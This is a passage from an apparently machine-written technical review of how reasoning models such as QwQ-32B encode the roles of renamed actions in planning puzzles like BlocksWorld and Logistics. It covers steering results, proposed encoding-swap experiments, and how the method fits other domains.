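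These problems affect how to interpret the result more than its direction. The correct and wrong encodings are similar in size, and QwQ-32B did worse when the researchers subtracted the correct ones, so its performance evidently depends to some extent on which encoding goes with which word.

### Why the effects might be small

Kharlapenko and colleagues give three reasons for the modest results. They chose simple methods because the traces are so long, and they lacked the computing power to try many settings. They also argue that an average at a fixed layer understates the benefit, because different namings respond best at different layers.

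The traces are long, which is a good reason to expect small effects. Steering changes the hidden states only at mentions within 1,000 tokens, and the model then writes many thousands more tokens with unaltered hidden states at every new mention. The software can weaken the effect further, because if it has to recompute stored results from earlier computations, it does so without the steering.

This defence would excuse almost any result. If steering a short window can't be expected to do much, finding no effect wouldn't have counted against the claim. A more convincing experiment would apply the vectors for longer and check whether the effect grows. If 1,000 tokens of steering raise accuracy by 1 or 2 points, steering every mention up to token 7,000 should raise it by more.

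The best argument for the claim is that the three methods agree, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Accuracy rose when the researchers added the encodings, fell when they subtracted them, and was higher with the correct averages than with shuffled ones. In the patching and subtraction experiments, they also compared correct vectors with wrong ones of a similar kind, so general disruption can't easily explain those results.

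But the researchers measured only how many puzzles the model solved. The encodings could raise accuracy by helping the model keep four confusing words apart, without containing any information about what the actions do. Testing whether they contain that information requires an intervention that should cause a particular wrong move if they do.

### Swapping the roles of two actions

Nobody has reported the most direct test for BlocksWorld, which is to swap the encodings of two actions and see whether the model plans as if their rules had been swapped. Li and Webb did the equivalent in small models that completed ABA and ABB patterns. Such edits can also work in much larger models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited the hidden states of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar.

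The researchers approximated each hidden state as a sum of pairs, each combining a word with its role in the sentence or formula. In "the economists stopped the polite tourists", they could then subtract the pair for "polite" describing the object and add the pair for "polite" describing the subject. When they asked the model to put the sentence into the present tense, it answered as if the input had been "the polite economists stopped the tourists". This worked 98% of the time for adjectives, and the average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90%.

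Changing a word's role usually required edits at many tokens. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the encoding of the word itself, replacing one word with another worked almost as well as it did with edits at many tokens, but changing a word's role worked much less often. A swap in BlocksWorld could fail for the same reason, because once the model has written thousands of tokens about attacking, information about what the action involves may be spread over all of them.

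#### What should count as a swap

A negative result is a real possibility. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested a multimodal model on short calculations by replacing an intermediate value with one from another problem. In one example, the original value was 2 and the next step added 3. The inserted value was 12, from a problem whose answer was 11. A model that used the inserted value should answer 15, while one that copied the other problem's answer would answer 11. The predicted answer did not appear in any of the 16 pairs of problems, at any layer or position tested.

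The experimenter should check the model's moves as well as its words, because an intervention can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) describes a robot model that writes a short plan and then moves one of its two arms. Swapping the internal representations of left and right changed the side named in the plan in 17 of 21 cases. In 8 of those 17, the robot still reached with the arm in its instructions, and in the other 9 it stopped. It never reached with the other arm. QwQ-32B could similarly write that an action's requirements had changed but keep choosing moves by the original rules.

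In BlocksWorld, pick up and put down are the best pair to swap because each involves a single object and they have opposite effects. The cooking words would make a good held-out naming, since they played no part in the cross-naming averages and the model solves 27% of the puzzles with them. There, "chop" means pick up, "serve" means put down, "season" means stack and "taste" means unstack. For the earlier example with three blocks, the two sets of rules lead to different plans:

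| Step | Original rules | Rules for "chop" and "serve" exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | taste C from A | taste C from A |
| 2 | serve C | chop C |
| 3 | chop A | serve A |
| 4 | season A from C | season A from C |
| 5 | chop B | serve B |
| 6 | season B from A | season B from A |

The second plan is illegal under the original rules, because "chop C" would mean picking up a block the hand is already holding. A damaged model might make that mistake once, but would be unlikely to produce the whole plan.

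#### How to run it

At each mention of "chop", the experimenter would subtract the cross-naming average for pick up and add the one for put down:

$$h_i^\ell \leftarrow h_i^\ell - \bar r_{\text{pick up}}^{\,\ell} + \bar r_{\text{put down}}^{\,\ell}.$$

Mentions of "serve" would get the reverse edit. Each edited state should start from the hidden state in an unaltered run, so that the changes don't build up from layer to layer. The averages should come only from the other namings, so that they contain nothing specific to "chop" or "serve".

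Testing single moves before whole plans would avoid much of the noise in the steering results. The model would read the first 7,000 tokens of one of its own traces with the swap in place, followed by a short description of a new state. The experimenter would then compare the probabilities it gives to "chop B" and "serve B". Each question would come in two versions:

| State | Unaltered model | Model with swapped roles | Model that just prefers "serve" |
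|---|---|---|---|
| hand empty; B clear and on the table | chop B | serve B | serve B |
| hand holding B | serve B | chop B | serve B |

A swap would count as a success only if both answers reversed. A model choosing at random would reverse both in a quarter of cases, so the success rate has to be well above 25%, and above the rate for random vectors of the same length. Swapping the encodings of "season" and "taste" instead should leave both answers unchanged.

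The experimenter could also estimate the highest swap rate to expect by exchanging the rules for "chop" and "serve" in the prompt itself and having the model write a new trace and answer the same questions. If it answered both correctly only 80% of the time, a swap rate of 70% would be close to the maximum.

The prompt and trace still state the original rules, so they will contradict the swapped encodings. The experimenter should run the test both normally and with attention to those statements blocked. If the answers reverse in both conditions, the model relies on the encodings even when it can attend to the stated rules. If they reverse only when that attention is blocked, the encodings are more of a fallback. If they don't reverse in either condition, the experimenter should try editing more of the surrounding tokens before concluding that the model doesn't use the encodings, given what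 McCoy and colleagues found about roles.

The experimenter should use the 14 earlier namings to choose the layers and the strength of the swap, leaving each naming out of the averages applied to it, and then run the test once on the cooking, abstract philosophical and invented words. A validator would check each whole plan under both the original and the exchanged rules. Every puzzle should need at least one pick up or put down, because a plan made up only of stacking and unstacking is legal under both sets of rules.

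## Repeating the test in other planning domains

In BlocksWorld, reasoning models can solve renamed problems, the encodings of several models converge, and QwQ-32B uses its encodings to choose moves. All three findings might carry over to other domains, but only the first has clear support there. That support comes from renamed Logistics problems and from the eight competition domains in which newer reasoning models kept between 59% and 94% of their accuracy. The evidence for the other two findings comes only from BlocksWorld.

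Nobody appears to have repeated the work on encodings in another planning domain. Debnath and colleagues studied seven domains, but they too report the effect of renaming on a model's plans only for BlocksWorld. Finding that encodings converge in a new domain wouldn't show that the model uses them there either, because Lepori and colleagues found that encodings learned from a prompt are often "largely inert" when a model has to use them for a new task.

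Kharlapenko and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other planning problems with a fixed set of actions, such as the Towers of Hanoi. They may well be right, but the Towers of Hanoi is an awkward problem to test this on.

### Domains with one or two actions

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The usual formal description has a single action, which moves a disc from whatever it rests on to a peg or another disc. Centring subtracts the mean over all actions, and with one action that mean is the encoding itself:

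$$\tilde r_{\text{move}} = r_{\text{move}} - r_{\text{move}} = 0.$$

A zero vector has no direction, so it cannot be compared across namings. Steering with it would also leave the model's computation unchanged, because mixing a hidden state $h$ with the zero vector gives $\tfrac23 h$, and restoring the original length gives back $h$. An experimenter who missed this might conclude that the encodings have no effect.

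Simple descriptions of Sokoban have two actions, moving the player and pushing a box. Centring then gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{move}} = \tfrac12\,(r_{\text{move}} - r_{\text{push}}) = -\,\tilde r_{\text{push}}.$$

The two vectors are exact opposites. If the similarity between words for the same action is 0.6, the similarity between words for different actions must be −0.6, so the second curve on the graph adds no information. In the control with wrong vectors, giving "push" the encoding of "move" reverses the correct vector. A gap between correct and wrong vectors could then come entirely from harm done by the reversed ones. To check this, the experimenter would need runs with no steering and runs with random vectors.

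When $k$ actions have centred encodings of equal length, the average similarity between different actions is the same-action similarity divided by $-(k-1)$, so the constraint matters less as the number of actions grows.

The test could still be run on Tower of Hanoi by comparing predicates. The usual description has three: a disc or peg is clear, a disc is on something, and one thing is smaller than another. Centring their representations leaves two independent directions, which is enough for a modest version of the test. But "smaller" never changes during play, so its encoding may differ from the other two only because the model mentions it in different kinds of sentence.

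Another way is to compare the roles of objects. Each move involves a disc that travels, the thing it leaves and the thing it lands on. An experimenter could average the hidden states at mentions of objects in each role, then subtract the mean of the three averages from each. The same disc can fill different roles in different moves, so its name should partly cancel out, but not completely, because pegs never travel and nothing can land on the smallest disc. Leaving out the pegs and the smallest disc would help, as would subtracting each object's own average first. The order of the objects in the sentence should also vary between namings. Otherwise, the encodings might match only because the travelling disc always comes first.

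Splitting Tower of Hanoi's single action into four (lifting from a peg, lifting from a disc, placing on a peg and placing on a disc) would let the original method work unchanged. But the new version would be close to BlocksWorld with a size rule and three places on the table, so finding convergence in it would add little evidence.

### Which domains suit the method

A domain suits this test if it has several actions, its plans use all of them often enough to give reliable averages, and the model solves a fair share of the renamed problems. The table lists the number of actions in the usual version of each domain, except where it names a simpler version.

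| Domain | Actions | Independent directions after centring | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | 1 | 0 | nothing left to compare |
| Simple Sokoban | 2 | 1 | the two encodings are exact opposites |
| Logistics with airplanes only | 3 | 2 | few roles to tell apart |
| BlocksWorld | 4 | 3 | already studied |
| Miconic (a lift) | 4 | 3 | going up and going down are mirror images |
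| Logistics | 6 | 5 | truck and airplane actions are very similar |
| Rovers | 9 | 8 | soil and rock actions are interchangeable |

A domain with more actions isn't always better for this test. In Rovers, swapping soil and rock throughout the rules leaves the rules unchanged, so only the names distinguish sampling soil from sampling rock. An encoding that depended only on an action's role would be the same for both, and it would be wrong to count that as a failure. Miconic has a weaker version of this problem, because turning the building upside down swaps the two directions of travel. Miconic is still attractive for a follow-up, since Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified it when random strings replaced the names.

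### Logistics as a worked case

In Logistics, trucks carry packages within a city and airplanes carry them between airports.

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load package p into truck t at place x | p is at x; t is at x | p is in t | p is at x |
| unload p from t at x | p is in t; t is at x | p is at x | p is in t |
| drive t from x to y | t is at x; x and y are in the same city | t is at y | t is at x |
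| load p into airplane a at x | p is at x; a is at x | p is in a | p is at x |
| unload p from a at x | p is in a; a is at x | p is at x | p is in a |
| fly a from x to y | a is at x; x and y are airports | a is at y | a is at x |

The rules for loading a truck and loading an airplane are the same except for the kind of vehicle. Once the names are gone, a model can tell the two actions apart only by checking how each vehicle travels.

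*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) presents a planner that is a graph-based neural network rather than a language model. The planner describes each action by its role, meaning the facts the action needs and changes, so renaming can't affect it. After training on seven domains, it solved on average 22.6% of the large test problems in an eighth, compared with 3.3% for random choice. Describing actions by role can therefore help in a new domain, but the paper suggests that it may not distinguish truck actions from airplane actions in Logistics.

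For a study of encodings, this similarity is useful because it shows how detailed the encodings are. Suppose an experimenter matches the six encodings in one naming to the average encodings from the other namings. There are 720 possible matchings, and the number of correct pairs depends on what the encodings capture:

| What the encodings capture | Chance of matching all six | Average number matched |
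|---|---|---|
| nothing about the role | 1 in 720 | 1 |
| the vehicle only | 1 in 36 | 2 |
| loading, unloading or travelling only | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| both | certain | 6 |

An average of three correct matches would be far better than chance, but a model that doesn't encode trucks and airplanes separately could also produce it. Such partial success is harder to see in BlocksWorld.

The experimenter could also isolate the vehicle by subtracting the encoding of loading an airplane from that of loading a truck. The difference should point in roughly the same direction as the corresponding differences for unloading and travelling. If it does so in every naming, the encodings consistently distinguish the two vehicles.

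Every puzzle should send at least one package to another city, because a package that travels within one city never requires an airplane. If the package starts and ends away from the airports, a plan for it takes 9 to 12 steps, depending on where the vehicles start, and uses all six actions. The plan loads a truck twice but an airplane only once, so the experimenter should average over the same number of mentions for each action. The objects need new names too, because common Logistics problems call the trucks t0 and t1 and the airplanes a0 and a1, which reveals which vehicles are which.

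Swapping encodings would then test whether the model uses them. If a package and a truck are in the same place, swapping the encodings of truck loading and truck unloading should make the model try to unload a package that isn't in the truck. Swapping the encodings of truck loading and airplane loading should make it use the word for loading an airplane when it loads a truck. If only the first swap worked, the model would seem to use its encoding of the operation but not of the vehicle.

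### Evidence from changed names

The nearest studies in other domains either change the names and measure the plans, or examine hidden states and leave the names alone.

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, on problems and plans from ten domains, with 40,000 examples for training and validation. For one version of the model, they replaced the names with symbols such as a_0 and p_3. They reassigned the symbols for each problem, so a_0 could stand for different actions in different problems. They introduced the symbols gradually during training and used them throughout the test.

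On 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, the model trained on ordinary names solved 82.9% and the one trained on symbols solved 71.4%. Most of the difference comes from Maintenance, where the first model solved 98% and the second solved none. Over the other nine domains, they averaged 81.2% and 79.3%, and in BlocksWorld the model trained on symbols did better, solving 100% rather than 90%. Belcamino and colleagues take the overall difference as confirmation that meaningful words help. The Maintenance result may reflect a real dependence on names, but because the two models performed similarly overall in the other domains, it would be worth checking the converted Maintenance files for errors first.

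Neither version solved any of 500 problems from two domains missing from the training data. Their plans rarely broke the rules but tended to wander or loop. The models could apparently identify legal moves in an unfamiliar domain but not reach the goal. Their success with arbitrary symbols in the ten familiar domains therefore seems to come more from recognizing a known structure than from a general ability to plan from new rules.

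This study does concern the roles of actions, because the model has to work out what a_0 does in each problem. But Belcamino and colleagues measured only the plans, and the model wrote no long reasoning trace. The model's hidden states would be worth examining, because the same symbol has different roles in different problems. An experimenter could hold the symbol constant and see whether its encoding changes with its role.

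In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write a Python program for each domain, meant to solve any problem in it. They tested GPT-4o on seven domains, each in its original version and two renamed ones. The "costumed" versions told a different but sensible story, such as a squirrel carrying nuts between trees instead of a ferry carrying cars. The anonymized versions used names like "action_1". The programs solved 76% of the problems in the original versions, 76% in the costumed versions and 35% in the anonymized versions.

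The exact tie is partly luck, since the costume renaming raised success in the Hiking domain from 33% to 100% and lowered it in the Spanner domain from 33% to zero. Each figure averages three programs, so one bad program can lower a domain's figure by 33 points. The drop from anonymizing names was also uneven, with about two-thirds of it coming from Ferry, where success fell from 100% to 1%, and Heavy, where it fell from 100% to zero.

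The costumes may help explain why gardening words were so hard for QwQ-32B. A story about a squirrel moving nuts is as coherent as one about a garden, but its words fit the actions. Since the costumes didn't hurt performance on average, QwQ-32B may have struggled with "plant" and "harvest" because the words conflicted with their roles, rather than because of the story's coherence. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model and writing a program for a whole domain is a different task from solving one puzzle. The programs are the study's only evidence of how GPT-4o interpreted the actions' roles, and outsiders can't record its hidden states.

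### Evidence from hidden states

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* examines internal representations more directly, but it keeps the original names. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on plans for BlocksWorld and an airplane-only version of Logistics. Partway through the model's plans, they used linear probes to predict which next actions were legal and which facts were true.

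In both domains, the probes for legality had F1 scores close to the maximum of 1 from the middle layers up, meaning they missed few legal actions and raised few false alarms. The probes for facts did less well. They identified whether the hand was empty, but were much worse at identifying which block was on which or, in Logistics, where a package was.

Accurate encodings didn't guarantee good plans. The researchers trained models on problems with three to five blocks and tested them on problems with six to ten. The legality probes remained accurate, yet the model trained on random sequences of legal moves never reached a goal.

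These probes mainly concern the state of the world. Whether a package can be loaded into an airplane depends on where both are at that moment, whereas the role of loading stays the same throughout the puzzle. The study also included no interventions. But it would be easy to adapt by training the legality probe on one naming and testing it on another. If the probe still worked, at least some information about what makes an action legal would have a form that doesn't depend on the names.

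*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-OSS-20B navigates a grid with walls. The model received the whole grid as text and chose among up, down, left and right. A small neural network reading the hidden states at three tokens recovered the contents of about 75% of the squares before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards. A separate probe predicted the model's next move with 41.5% accuracy before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

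Reasoning therefore doesn't make every kind of information easier to read from the hidden states. The representation of the map may have weakened as the model chose a move, or it may still have been readable at other tokens, since the probes covered only a few positions. Either way, this study doesn't contradict the convergence in QwQ-32B, because it also examines the state of the world and doesn't change any names.

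Two results suggest precautions for work in new domains. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe recovered only 39% of the squares while a neural network recovered 76%, so averages and cosine similarities might miss information stored non-linearly. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves by patching only when they replaced the hidden states at all layers at once, so failure to steer a model at one layer in Logistics would be only weak evidence that it doesn't use the encodings.

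In a behavioural test that resembles the problem of misleading names, Arghal and colleagues placed a key on a grid that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games. Giving the key a neutral name would show how much of this behaviour is due to the word.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what encodings are like without a reasoning trace. The researchers took Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states for descriptions of states and actions in nine domains, then trained a small network to predict the next state. For problems used in training, the correct state was among the network's top five of 128 candidates 99.7% of the time. When the network was trained on one domain and tested on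 another, the figure was 6.6%, barely above the 3.9% expected by chance. The best transfer was 22.3%, from Ferry to Logistics, which both involve transport.

Shlomi and colleagues think the hidden states may group situations by their wording rather than by the roles of the things in them, so that the states for picking up a block and loading a car onto a ferry have little in common. The small network may also have learned effects too specific to one domain, and the experiments can't separate these explanations. Repeating them with hidden states from late in a reasoning trace would show whether reasoning makes the states reflect roles that different domains share.

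### Problems without a fixed list of actions

Kharlapenko and colleagues chose BlocksWorld partly because it has a small, well-defined set of actions and predicates. They say the same changes would be difficult to isolate in open-ended mathematics or natural-language reasoning, and they leave open whether their findings extend to those areas.

The first difficulty is that centred encodings depend on the list of possible steps, and mathematics has no agreed list. A mathematician might substitute, factorise, argue by contradiction or introduce a helpful new definition. Suppose the encoding of "substitute" is (4, 1) and that of "factorise" is (3, 2). If these are the only two items, centring makes them exact opposites, with a similarity of −1. Adding "induction" at (−1, 0) moves the mean to (2, 1). The centred encodings of "substitute" and "factorise" become (2, 0) and (1, 1), and their similarity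 rises to 0.71, even though the model's hidden states haven't changed.

Mentions of actions are also harder to find in proofs. A BlocksWorld plan has to name every action, but a proof can factorise an expression without using the word "factorise". A longer proof may divide one step into several, so two experimenters would count different actions in the same text. They could average hidden states over whole passages instead, but they would first have to decide which passages perform the same step.

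The Mystery prompt can replace every important word because it also states every rule. A problem about prime numbers, however, relies on a great deal of unstated mathematics. If the experimenter replaces "prime" with "harmony" without defining it, the problem may become impossible. Adding the definition makes the problem fair again, but a capable model may then immediately recognise that it describes prime numbers.

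A small invented system would be a more manageable next step than ordinary mathematics. It could have six arbitrarily named rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and the model's task would be to turn one string into another. The rules would give the experimenter a complete list of actions to centre over, and a simple program could check each answer. Because the system would be new, a model couldn't solve it by recalling a familiar puzzle. Convergence there would extend the findings beyond moving objects around, but it would still concern a closed list of rules, whereas open-ended mathematics also involves deciding which steps to consider.
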